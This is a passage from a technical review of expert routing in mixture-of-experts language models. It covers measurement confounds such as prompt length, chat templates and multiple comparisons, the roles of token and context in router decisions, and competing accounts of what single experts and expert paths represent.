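The withdrawn finding concerned a system that keeps 40 percent of the experts in fast memory and fetches the others when needed. Requests about industrial process diagnostics seemed to need 57.2 percent fewer fetches when run together than a mixture of requests did. When Zhang rewrote the requests with twelve prompt forms in two languages, applied the chat template and recorded up to 384 tokens per reply, that saving fell to 5.9 percent. Only two of the six categories (office and legal work, and questions about documents) still differed clearly from the mixture. The original result had also held on requests set aside for confirmation, so a second sample gives no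 protection if it has the same flaw as the first.

The chat template creates a similar problem. Its opening tokens come before the user's words, so they receive the same codes in every prompt, apart from rounding differences. If two prompts each have 20 such tokens followed by 20 from the user, their mean per-token Jaccard cannot fall below 0.5. It is better to run the model with the template and exclude the template's tokens from the comparison, because running the model without the template changes how it behaves.

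### Text length

Avinash describes the cosine measure as robust to differences in prompt length because each signature adds up to one. This normalization removes the effect of length on the totals but not on the noise. By the formula above, the cosine expected by chance in OLMoE rises from 0.53 for 8 tokens to 0.95 for 128, so a category with longer texts can appear more uniform than it is.

Length can also distort entropy. Jeffrey Shorthill, an independent developer, gave DeepSeek-R1 168 prompts at 12 levels of complexity and averaged the normalised entropy of the router's probabilities over each prompt's tokens. Entropy rose with complexity (rank correlation 0.84, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵), and he found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model.

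He then found that the more complex prompts were also longer, and that token count predicted entropy better than complexity did, with a correlation of 0.88. When he used only the entropy at each prompt's last token, its correlation with complexity was 0.02. He withdrew the claim and the ten experiments behind it.

Shorthill's explanation is that entropy rises with a token's position, so longer prompts contain more high-entropy tokens. This alone does not fit the last-token result, since the last token of a long prompt comes late and should also have high entropy. Both results would fit if entropy rose and then levelled off early. For example, if entropy is 0.5 for the first 10 tokens of any prompt and 0.9 after that, the average is 0.70 for a 20-token prompt and 0.86 for a 100-token prompt, but the last token has an entropy of 0.9 in both.

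The simplest remedy is to compare texts of equal length. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) packs the texts for each subject to the same token count and the same distribution of lengths, then selects the eight most useful experts per layer for each subject. Changing the subject replaced 22 to 30 percent of the selected experts, while halving or doubling the text length replaced no more than about 8 percent, so in this case subject affected the selection more than length did. When equal lengths are impractical, researchers can cut all texts to the same number of tokens or compare only tokens at the same positions.

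### Matched pairs

A matched-pair design addresses several of these problems at once. The researcher writes each prompt in two versions that differ only in the feature under study, checks with the model's tokenizer that both have the same number of tokens, and analyses the difference within each pair. Topic, length, template and most of the words are then the same in both versions. Shorthill adopted this design after the withdrawal, using 30 pairs of prompts in which the two versions differed by one word.

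The analysis uses one number per pair, such as the entropy of version 1 minus that of version 2. Thousands of tokens from 30 pairs count as only 30 observations, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent. If the feature has no effect, positive and negative differences should be equally common and about equally large. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks this by ranking the differences by size, ignoring sign, and comparing the rank totals of the positive and negative differences.

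In prefill, the tokens before the first changed word have identical codes in both versions, so including them in an average dilutes any effect. The changed word will usually receive a different code because it is a different word. The comparison therefore needs a second set of pairs, with the same substitution in sentences where it should not matter. The evidence for an effect is how much more the codes differ in the first set than in the second.

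Matched pairs can also be used to measure how much a confound contributes. Zhang put the same records into a fixed template and into varied ones, and compared how much grouping requests by category reduced the number of distinct experts at each step. Over the first tokens of the replies, the fixed template increased the apparent reduction by 19.4 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the category. Since the records were the same, the wording of the template caused the increase, either directly or by changing what the model wrote.

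### Many comparisons

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each, or 10,240 layer-expert pairs. A researcher who tests every pair for a difference between two kinds of prompt, and accepts every result with p below 0.05, should expect about 512 false positives even if routing does not differ between them. The number can vary widely around 512 because the tests are linked. The router always picks eight experts, so when one runs more often, others must run less.

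The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,240 tests, p must be below 0.05/10,240, or about 0.000005. This makes even one false hit unlikely, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. It rules out a quick permutation test, too, since the smallest p-value that 999 random shuffles can produce is 0.001, and reaching the corrected threshold would take more than 200,000 shuffles. The correction is much milder with fewer tests. Chen and colleagues fixed three main hypotheses before running the analysis, so their threshold was 0.05/3.

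The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with a limit of 0.05 × i/10,240, which is about 0.0005 for the 100th smallest. The researcher accepts the result with the largest p-value that meets its limit, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted results should be false, although strong dependence between the tests can weaken this guarantee.

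Picking the most striking layer or expert is also a form of multiple testing, even when no p-value is calculated. Choi and colleagues plot each model's most discriminative layer to illustrate how code, mathematics, medical and legal requests favour different experts, so their plots show the largest difference rather than a typical one. The same caution applies to studies of a single expert, such as *Expert 114*, which examines one of the 10,240 experts in Qwen3.5.

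The best protection is to choose experts on one set of texts and measure them on another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* used 64 documents from each of nine groups of text to find the experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons specific to a group. It applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the tests for each model, then counted how often the chosen experts ran on 64 new documents per group. In Qwen3.5, a group's experts received 31 percent of the selections on new text from that group and 12 percent on new text from the other groups.

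## Why a token gets the code it gets

A router's only input is one token's hidden state, so anything that affects the code must first affect that hidden state. The hidden state starts out depending only on the token, and each layer adds information from the surrounding text. Researchers have disagreed about how much routing depends on the token itself and how much on its context. The best evidence suggests that the balance changes with layer depth.

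### Similar hidden states give similar logits

Wang and colleagues start from a simple limit on how much the router logits of two tokens can differ:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two hidden states, P is the router's matrix, and the bars around a vector mean its length. ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. In the toy layer this factor is 1.91, so two hidden states that are 0.1 apart have lists of eight logits that are at most 0.19 apart. For the toy token (2, 1), expert 6 takes the last place in the code because its logit is 0.5 higher than expert 1's, so a change this small cannot alter the code.

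Their Proposition 1 tightens the limit by using the fact that real hidden states have large components in some directions and tiny ones in others. Let Π keep the part of a vector that lies in the r main directions, and let I − Π keep the remainder. Splitting the difference between the hidden states into these two parts gives

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

If nearly all of the difference lies in the main directions, the last term is close to zero, so two tokens that are close in those directions must have similar logits.

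Tokens whose hidden states are far apart may have similar router logits or very different ones. In Qwen3.5, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the router produces 256 logits, so the hidden state can move in at least 1,792 independent directions without changing any logit.

To check this, Wang and colleagues took all pairs of tokens in 16 OpenWebText texts and plotted the distance between their hidden states against the distance between their logits, at the middle layer of five models. In every model the points formed a triangle, because pairs with close hidden states always had close logits, while pairs with distant hidden states could have close or distant logits. Whole texts with similar average hidden states also used similar experts, and mathematical texts had hidden states more similar to one another's than to those of general web text. This would explain why texts on different subjects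 tend to use different experts.

Wang and colleagues say that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert usage. The triangle supports only sufficiency, because many pairs with distant hidden states also had similar logits.

The proposition also bounds only the logits, so codes can still change when experts' logits are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the minor directions by keeping only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 and rerouting 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. The last places in a code therefore depend on details of the hidden state that contribute little to its overall position.

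### How a router's rows form

The geometric account doesn't explain why a router's row for an expert points in a particular direction. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives an explanation from the training rule. When a token with hidden state h goes to an expert, training adds a multiple of h to that expert's row. The multiple is positive if a higher score would have improved the prediction and negative if it would have made it worse. The row thus becomes a weighted sum of the hidden states that the expert has processed. Training also adds multiples of h to the expert's input weights, so a token that scores highly for an expert should also produce a strong response inside it.

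Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, higher router scores correlated with stronger responses in the selected experts. They also trained a small model whose router had no learned rows. Instead, each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to its own hidden state. This model balanced load across experts better than the versions with learned routers and predicted text only slightly worse, which suggests that an average of past hidden states can largely replace a learned row.

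### Directions that all tokens share

Load balancing also shapes the rows. Wang and colleagues' proof that it makes the router ignore what all tokens share, their Proposition 2, writes each hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the common part and the token-specific parts ξᵢ average to zero. When logits are small, the softmax is nearly linear. Each expert's share is then about 1/E, where E is the number of experts, plus 1/E times the gap between its logit and the average logit. Averaged over all tokens, the token-specific parts cancel and only the effect of μ remains:

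average share of expert e ≈ 1/E + (1/E) × (pₑ · μ − average of p · μ over all experts)

Here pₑ is the router's row for expert e. The shares are equal only if pₑ · μ is the same for every expert.

Suppose μ is (1, 0) in the toy layer. It adds 1.0 to the logit of expert 3 and −1.0 to the logit of expert 5, so the router would overuse expert 3. To remove this imbalance, training would have to give all eight rows the same first number. Routing would then depend only on the second number of the hidden state.

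*Demons in the Detail* found that balancing within small batches prevents experts from specialising, and the proposition may also explain why. In a batch that is all mathematics, μ includes whatever distinguishes mathematics from other text. The penalty then pushes the router to ignore the direction it would need to send mathematics to particular experts. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by training models.

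Ahrac and colleagues trained two small models from the same starting point, one with the usual penalty and one with adjustable biases instead. They then measured the average cosine similarity between different experts' rows.

| Layer | With the penalty | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The penalty depends on every expert's probability for every token, so training adds a multiple of each hidden state to every expert's row, even if the expert did not run. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that this leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart. The cosines alone do not establish that, because adding the same vector to every row would make the rows more alike but shift every logit equally, leaving the selection unchanged. The model with the penalty also had a second penalty on large logits, which could have contributed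 to the difference.

### Scrambled text

A router's rows are built from hidden states that occurred in training, so unusual text should match them less well. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling or reversing the tokens of 16 texts. They measured router confidence, which is the highest probability the router gives any expert (0.52 for the first toy token), averaged over the tokens. Confidence was lower for the scrambled texts than for the originals, and the hidden states of the reversed texts were less aligned with the router's rows.

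Shuffling changes only the order of the tokens, so the drop in confidence must come from context. This result doesn't show whether confidence could flag unusual prompts, because real prompts differ from ordinary text much less than shuffled ones do. Detecting the drop also requires the logits.

### The claim that routing ignores context

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that routing depends on the word alone. They trained open models with 32 experts per layer, two of which run for each token, and plotted where tokens from different sources went. Tokens from web pages, books and code were spread fairly evenly over most experts, but occurrences of the same token were not. The token "ed" went mostly to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or formed part of "led". Another expert received "have", "has" and "had".

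Vocabulary also explained some apparent specialisation by subject. Expert 21 received much of the code and mathematics, but its top tokens included "=" and the line break, which are common in both. Xue and colleagues concluded that the models route by token identity and that context has little effect. They saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, and suggested that Mixtral differs because its developers probably built it from an already trained dense model.

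Their plots show a small exception. Some experts were used more at certain positions in a text, which token identity alone would not produce.

### The same word in different senses

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (February 2025), Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues tested whether a word's meaning affects its routing. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others the sense differs, as when "carry" is applied to camping gear and to sound. They prompted the model to define the word in context and supplied the start of the answer, up to the word itself.

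They corrected the overlap between codes for chance. If two codes of k experts share o of them, and the layer has N experts, then

score = (o/k − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

Identical codes score 1, and random codes average 0. In the toy layer, two codes that share one of their two experts score (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

In all six models, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, the codes overlapped more when the word was used in the same sense (p < 0.001). The difference was small, at most a few hundredths on average, and largest in the middle layers. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be more alike in topic, so the experiment is stronger evidence that context affects the codes than that meaning does.

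A second experiment kept the sentence fixed and changed the word, for example replacing "glorious" in a remark about a show with "splendid" or "notable". The codes for the original word overlapped more with those for the closer synonym, again in all six models. The models could produce this result without using context, because the vectors for "glorious" and "splendid" may already be similar before the first layer.

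Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on context in gpt-oss-20b when they compared the word "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text. The two uses shared many experts at the first layer and fewer at later ones. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a model with 1,024 experts per layer. Even at the first layer, the experts chosen for "bank" in a river phrase and in a finance phrase had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.14. Each of these examples involves a single word.

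### Word and context at each layer of Qwen3.5

Hayashi and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 C programs, which also show how the effect changes with depth. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap of the codes at matched positions. "Equivalent programs" compile to the same instructions and differ almost only in comments and blank lines.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
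|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

At layer 0, the code depends mostly on the token. The code overlap for identical tokens is still below 1, partly because attention mixes in some context before the first router runs. Towards the middle layers, the codes of identical tokens in different places become less alike and those of different tokens become more alike, as we would expect if context makes up a growing part of the hidden state. The last layers show no steady trend. For identical tokens, overlap rises at layer 34 and falls again at layer 38.

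Context affects which experts a token gets even in equivalent programs, since identical tokens in those programs still differed in some of their experts. Rounding probably explains little of this difference, because Ma and colleagues found that rounding changed less than 2 percent of expert choices in Qwen3.

The effect also grew as texts diverged. Hayashi and colleagues followed 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to one token and then continued separately. Just after the split, identical tokens had an overlap of 0.58. After 200 more tokens, the overlap had fallen to 0.29, still 18 times the chance level, but only about 2 percent of positions still had matching tokens, so the later figure comes from very few cases.

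In equivalent programs, codes were more stable for identical C keywords, with an overlap of 0.69, than for identical numbers, with 0.52. Numbers were also among the tokens whose routing differed most between two engines in Ma and colleagues' test, so the codes of digits seem unusually sensitive. Overlap did not differ detectably between layers with Gated DeltaNet and layers with standard attention.

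All these programs answer the same request to sort a list, so the study probably understates how much a completely different context would change a token's code. The matched tokens also cover only about 26 percent of the text.

### Why the results differ from OpenMoE's

Wang and colleagues attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training. The model was weak, scoring 26.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent. If a model makes little use of context in its predictions, its hidden states may contain little context for a router to respond to.

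Hayashi and colleagues point instead to the analysis, which showed only one layer. Xue and colleagues plotted the third layer with experts, after seeing no significant differences between layers. Only every sixth layer of their 8-billion-parameter model has experts, so the third of these is already well into the network, and depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

How OpenMoE counts tokens probably matters too. Its plots pool all occurrences of a token, so they show which experts the token usually goes to, but not whether the exceptions depend on context. The examples also include word fragments such as "ed", whose function varies little between sentences. Neither group of critics tested its explanation on OpenMoE.

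The later results support part of OpenMoE's claim. In Qwen3.5, identical tokens shared more experts than different tokens at every layer. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found that common tokens explain part of the neuron overlap between subjects.

### Questions in two languages

Mixed-language text is another way to vary the words and their setting. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took factual questions in English and nine other languages and made two mixed versions of each. One kept English grammar and inserted words from the other language, such as a Korean book title in an English sentence. The other kept the other language's grammar and inserted English words. They then used cosine similarity to compare each mixed question's routing signature with those of its English and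 other-language versions.

| Model | Grammar of the mixed question | Similarity to the English question | Similarity to the other-language question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | English | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Other language | 0.879 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | English | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Other language | 0.905 | 0.944 |

Both models routed the mixed question more like the question whose grammar it shared. Phi-3.5-MoE also shifted its routing towards the language that supplied the grammar, but it routed both kinds of mixed question more like the non-English version than the English one.

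Park and colleagues attribute the shift to grammar, but the vocabulary changed as well. English tokens made up 59 percent of the tokens in questions with English grammar and 40 percent in the others. More English tokens would make routing more like that of an English question even if the router responded to each token separately. The researchers repeated their analysis of hidden states in two dense models using questions with a balanced mixture of tokens, and the effect of grammar became smaller but remained. They don't report this check for routing. In another test on hidden states, they kept the words but changed their order. The language of the words determined which side a question fell on, and grammar changed only how far it fell to that side.

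The experiment supports the geometric account more clearly. For each mixed question, Park and colleagues measured how much closer its hidden states were to the English version than to the other-language version, and did the same for its routing. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.70, so questions whose hidden states were closer to the English version usually had routing that was closer to it too.

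### Contributions from earlier layers

A token's hidden state is the sum of its initial vector and everything that earlier attention and expert layers have added. The router is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each of these parts, and a routing decision can be traced back through the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the logits of four models in this way in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*.

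Suppose the toy token's hidden state (2, 1) is the sum of three parts. Multiplying each part by the router's rows gives that part's contribution to each logit.

| Part of the hidden state | Vector | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 6 | Variance over all 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token's initial vector | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Attention | (0, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
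| Earlier expert layers | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | – |

The router would pick experts 1 and 3 from the token's initial vector alone. The other two parts raise expert 6's score above expert 1's, so the actual code is {3, 6}.

Li and colleagues measure a part's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts. A part that adds the same amount to every expert's logit has zero variance and cannot affect which experts are selected. Real models also rescale the hidden state before the router, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The method applies that factor to every part, so the contributions still add up to the logit.

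The method was applied to the first 32 tokens of web texts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. The token's initial vector had a strong direct influence on routing in the first two expert layers, but this influence then fell quickly. Attention influenced routing mainly in the same layer or soon after. Beyond the first few layers, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually had the most influence.

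The word can still matter after two layers, because an early expert's output depends on the word and can carry information about it to later routers. The method counts this as a contribution from the expert layer and does not separate the part due to the word from the part due to the context.

A few experts influenced routing far beyond the next layer. In Qwen3, expert 92 at layer 2 (counting from 0) had the strongest influence of any expert on nearly all later layers, while expert 68 at layer 1 strongly affected only the next one. In OLMoE, expert 9 at layer 1 and expert 14 at layer 4 were among the experts that stood out.

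Li and colleagues tested the OLMoE result by removing each layer-1 expert's contribution from the logits of later layers, one expert at a time, and measuring how many places the top eight experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9's contribution reordered the top experts at layers 5, 10 and 15, while removing any other expert's had little effect. Across all 64 layer-1 experts, variance and movement in the ranking had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a useful but imperfect guide to influence.

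Setting expert 9's whole output to zero also removed the strong influence of layer 4, which indicates that expert 14 depends on expert 9 for its effect. One early expert can therefore shape a token's codes through much of the model, which is one way codes at different layers come to share information.

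## What single experts and whole paths stand for

An expert's number is only an index, but the expert might have a stable function that people could name. If so, a routing code would read like a short list of topics or tasks. Four studies from 2026 disagree on this, describing experts as generalists that serve every subject, as specialists in one narrow task, as specialists in several unrelated things, or as units that have a clear meaning only when combined into paths.

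Some of these claims are compatible because the studies examined different units and different tokens. The main conflict is over whether one short description can predict when an expert will run. In a direct comparison, descriptions that listed several unrelated uses predicted this better than short ones, though still not well.

### An early negative result

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts devoted to subjects such as mathematics or biology. Their model, Mixtral-8x7B, runs 2 of 8 experts at each of 32 layers. At the first, middle and last layers, they counted how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Each expert's share was almost the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. Form seemed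 to matter more than topic. For example, the model repeatedly sent the indentation in Python code to the same experts.

With 8 experts, each handles a quarter of all tokens on average, which leaves little room for specialists. But Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, also found few specialists in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. They took about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and divided each part's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10 percent of all tokens but 20 percent of the tokens an expert receives, the ratio is 2. A few experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

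Each part of the Pile mixes many topics and kinds of sentence. These results are therefore evidence against experts that specialize in a whole source, but they provide little evidence about whether experts have narrower functions.

### The same few experts in every subject

In January 2026, *The Illusion of Specialization* argued that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. The researchers tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine domains, recorded the routers' weights at the last token of each question, and averaged them by domain. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80 percent of domains. From these, they selected the committee members that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains.

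The committees had one to five members per layer. The top-k experts for two different domains had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.87 in all three models, far above the 0.03 to 0.07 expected by chance in Qwen3 and OLMoE. In OLMoE and Qwen3, the routers repeatedly sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members, but spread technical terms over many experts.

The committees' share of the routing exceeded half in only 5 of Qwen3's 48 layers and in none of OLMoE's 16. The largest share in Qwen3 was 67 percent, for a committee of five. Qwen3 runs eight experts per token, so any five that ran on every token would take 62.5 percent if all eight had equal weight.

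The paper also reports Gini coefficients, which are 0 when all experts get equal weight and approach 1 when one expert gets all the weight. They averaged 0.90 in OLMoE and 0.95 in Qwen3. A layer that always chose the same k of its n experts, with equal weights, would have a coefficient of 1 − k/n, which is 0.88 for OLMoE and 0.94 for Qwen3. The reported averages are therefore about what we would expect if each layer gave nearly the same code to every question.

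The choice of token could explain why the same committee appears across subjects. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words in every subject, such as "Answer:", and routers tend to send identical tokens to the same experts. The committee may just be the experts that process this ending.

A second test used 1,000 web texts in ten languages, grouped by language instead of subject. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but their members were mostly different. Of the 28 committee members across the 14 layers reported, only 8 were also on the same layer's MMLU committee.

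The researchers also blocked the committee at one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the model failed to answer more than a third of the questions. This shows that these experts matter, but the researchers did not test whether blocking other experts that run as often would do the same damage.

### One narrow task per expert

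Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts do have describable functions, but that these are narrower than subject areas. For example, expert 17 at layer 15 of OLMoE runs inside formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and promotes the closing brackets. Expert 12 at layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

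They began with the neurons inside experts, the intermediate numbers an expert computes on the way to its output. To see how many neurons it takes to detect a concept, they used k-sparse probing, where k is the number of neurons, not experts. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They kept the tokens that the router sent to a given expert and found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. Then they trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier works with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

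Across 12 models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually needed more. Part of this advantage may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues report results for the best layer for each concept and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer. The router also partly sorts the tokens before they reach the probe.

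Whole experts were labelled using the tokens where they had the largest effect on the hidden state, measured as the expert's gate weight times the length of its output vector. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages where this effect peaked highest, along with the next tokens that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second model then read the description and judged which of 20 other passages fitted it, 10 of which involved the expert. F1 scores were above 0.8 for most experts and above 0.9 for many in Qwen3, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time.

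These scores show that the labels describe the tokens that activate an expert most strongly, but not that they cover the other tokens it processes. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, and closing LaTeX brackets make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. Unless expert 17 runs very rarely, it must also process other kinds of tokens.

Herbst and colleagues also tested labels on new sentences. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used the label to write 20 sentences. Each sentence contained a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score the expert should raise. In a sentence about "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight experts at its layer that contributed most to the target's score. On sentences written for other experts, it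 was inactive 80 percent of the time.

Both figures should be compared with a baseline. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is among the top eight contributors. The average expert does not run for 87.5 percent of tokens, so 80 percent is unremarkable. The experts also ran consistently on the sentences written for them, which is stronger evidence because it means the labels predicted some of their routing on new text.

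Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts specialise in broad or narrow parts of the vocabulary. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they take this as evidence that the experts specialise narrowly. But dividing tokens into finer categories tends to raise this kind of score anyway, so the gap overstates how narrow the experts are.

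### Several unrelated uses per expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert serves a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features, which they call superposed specialisation. Their example is expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, whose uses include words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Researchers give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle several unrelated features. Such features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing within small batches also gives each expert a little of every subject.

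To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line scores every feature in the dictionary, keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to make the result x̂ as close to x as possible. Many features match something recognisable, such as names of electronic parts. For gpt-oss-20b, the dictionary has 131,072 features, and the version used here keeps about 128 of them per token.

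Lasy and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each expert to predict from these features whether the expert would be selected. They compared these regressions with predictors that used other information, on about a million tokens at layer 12.

| Information given to the predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Current token | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.356 |
| Hidden state reduced to 128 principal components | 0.536 |
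| The 128 largest numbers in the hidden state | 0.586 |
| Active autoencoder features | 0.730 |

The features therefore contain much of what determines routing at this layer, and the current token alone contains little. The token mattered more in OLMoE, where it scored 0.564 by itself and the features scored 0.740. In gpt-oss-20b, the features scored 0.79 at layer 20 but only 0.44 at layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduces hidden states least accurately.

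Next, Lasy and colleagues looked for the features that most affect whether each expert is selected. They defined an expert's routing margin as its logit minus the kth highest logit among the other experts, so an expert runs when its margin is positive. In the toy layer, expert 6 has a logit of 1.5 and must exceed expert 1's 1.0, so its margin is 0.5. Suppose one feature contributes (0, 1) to the hidden state (2, 1). This raises expert 6's logit by 0.5 and leaves expert 1's unchanged, so the feature accounts for the whole margin. The method estimates this effect for every active feature and favours features that raise an expert's margin mainly on tokens where that expert is selected.

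To check whether an expert's features are related, they had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for 20 random features.

This is good evidence against an expert having a single narrow function, but weaker evidence against it having a broad one. Lasy and colleagues say that an expert with one coherent domain should occupy one cluster. But with 50 clusters, features for anatomy, diseases and surgery might fall into three, even though a medical expert would use them all. The result also shows that an expert's features are more related to each other than random features are.

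Finally, they used the features to label the experts. For each expert, they gave a language model passages for 45 features, including passages where the feature was active but the expert did not run, and the model wrote a description. Another model used the description to judge 100 passages per expert, 15 with tokens that had been routed to the expert and 85 with none. Lasy and colleagues tested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back* in the same way.

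| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from autoencoder features | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Labels from the expert's strongest passages (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The reported gain over token lists differs between versions of *RouterInterp*. The final abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 57 percent. An earlier workshop abstract gives 77 percent, and the October 2026 text, which contains the scores above, gives about 65 percent.

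Herbst and colleagues' method scored much lower in this comparison than in their own test. The passages included weaker examples, positives were rarer, and the judging model had stricter instructions. In OLMoE, 19 percent of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed the winning method, so an independent replication would be useful.

In one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, even the best labels matched only 64 percent of the passages that involved the expert, and more than half of the passages they matched did not involve it. The labels are also long, because each is meant to summarise 45 features, and a longer list has more chances to match a passage.

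### Paths instead of experts

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that a single expert has mixed meanings, but argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through has a consistent one. Their starting point is that the router ignores most of the hidden state.

Since the logits are Ph, a direction perpendicular to every row of the router's matrix P adds nothing to any logit. To separate such directions from the rest, Ye and colleagues use the singular value decomposition P = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V that go with nonzero singular values are perpendicular unit vectors, and every row of P is a combination of them. The hidden state then splits into two parts:

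visible part = VVᵀh

blind part = h − VVᵀh

The blind part of h is perpendicular to every row of P, so multiplying it by P gives zero, and the visible part produces all the logits. Suppose a router has two experts with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and h = (2, 1). The logits are 3 and −3. Both rows lie along the direction (1, 1), so the visible part is the projection of h onto that direction, (1.5, 1.5), and the blind part is the remainder, (0.5, −0.5). The visible part gives the same logits as h, 3 and −3, and the blind part gives 0 for both experts.

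In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the part of the hidden state visible to a layer's router has at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions. Ye and colleagues call this part control and the remaining, blind part content. The selected experts process both, so content at one layer can affect routing at later layers.

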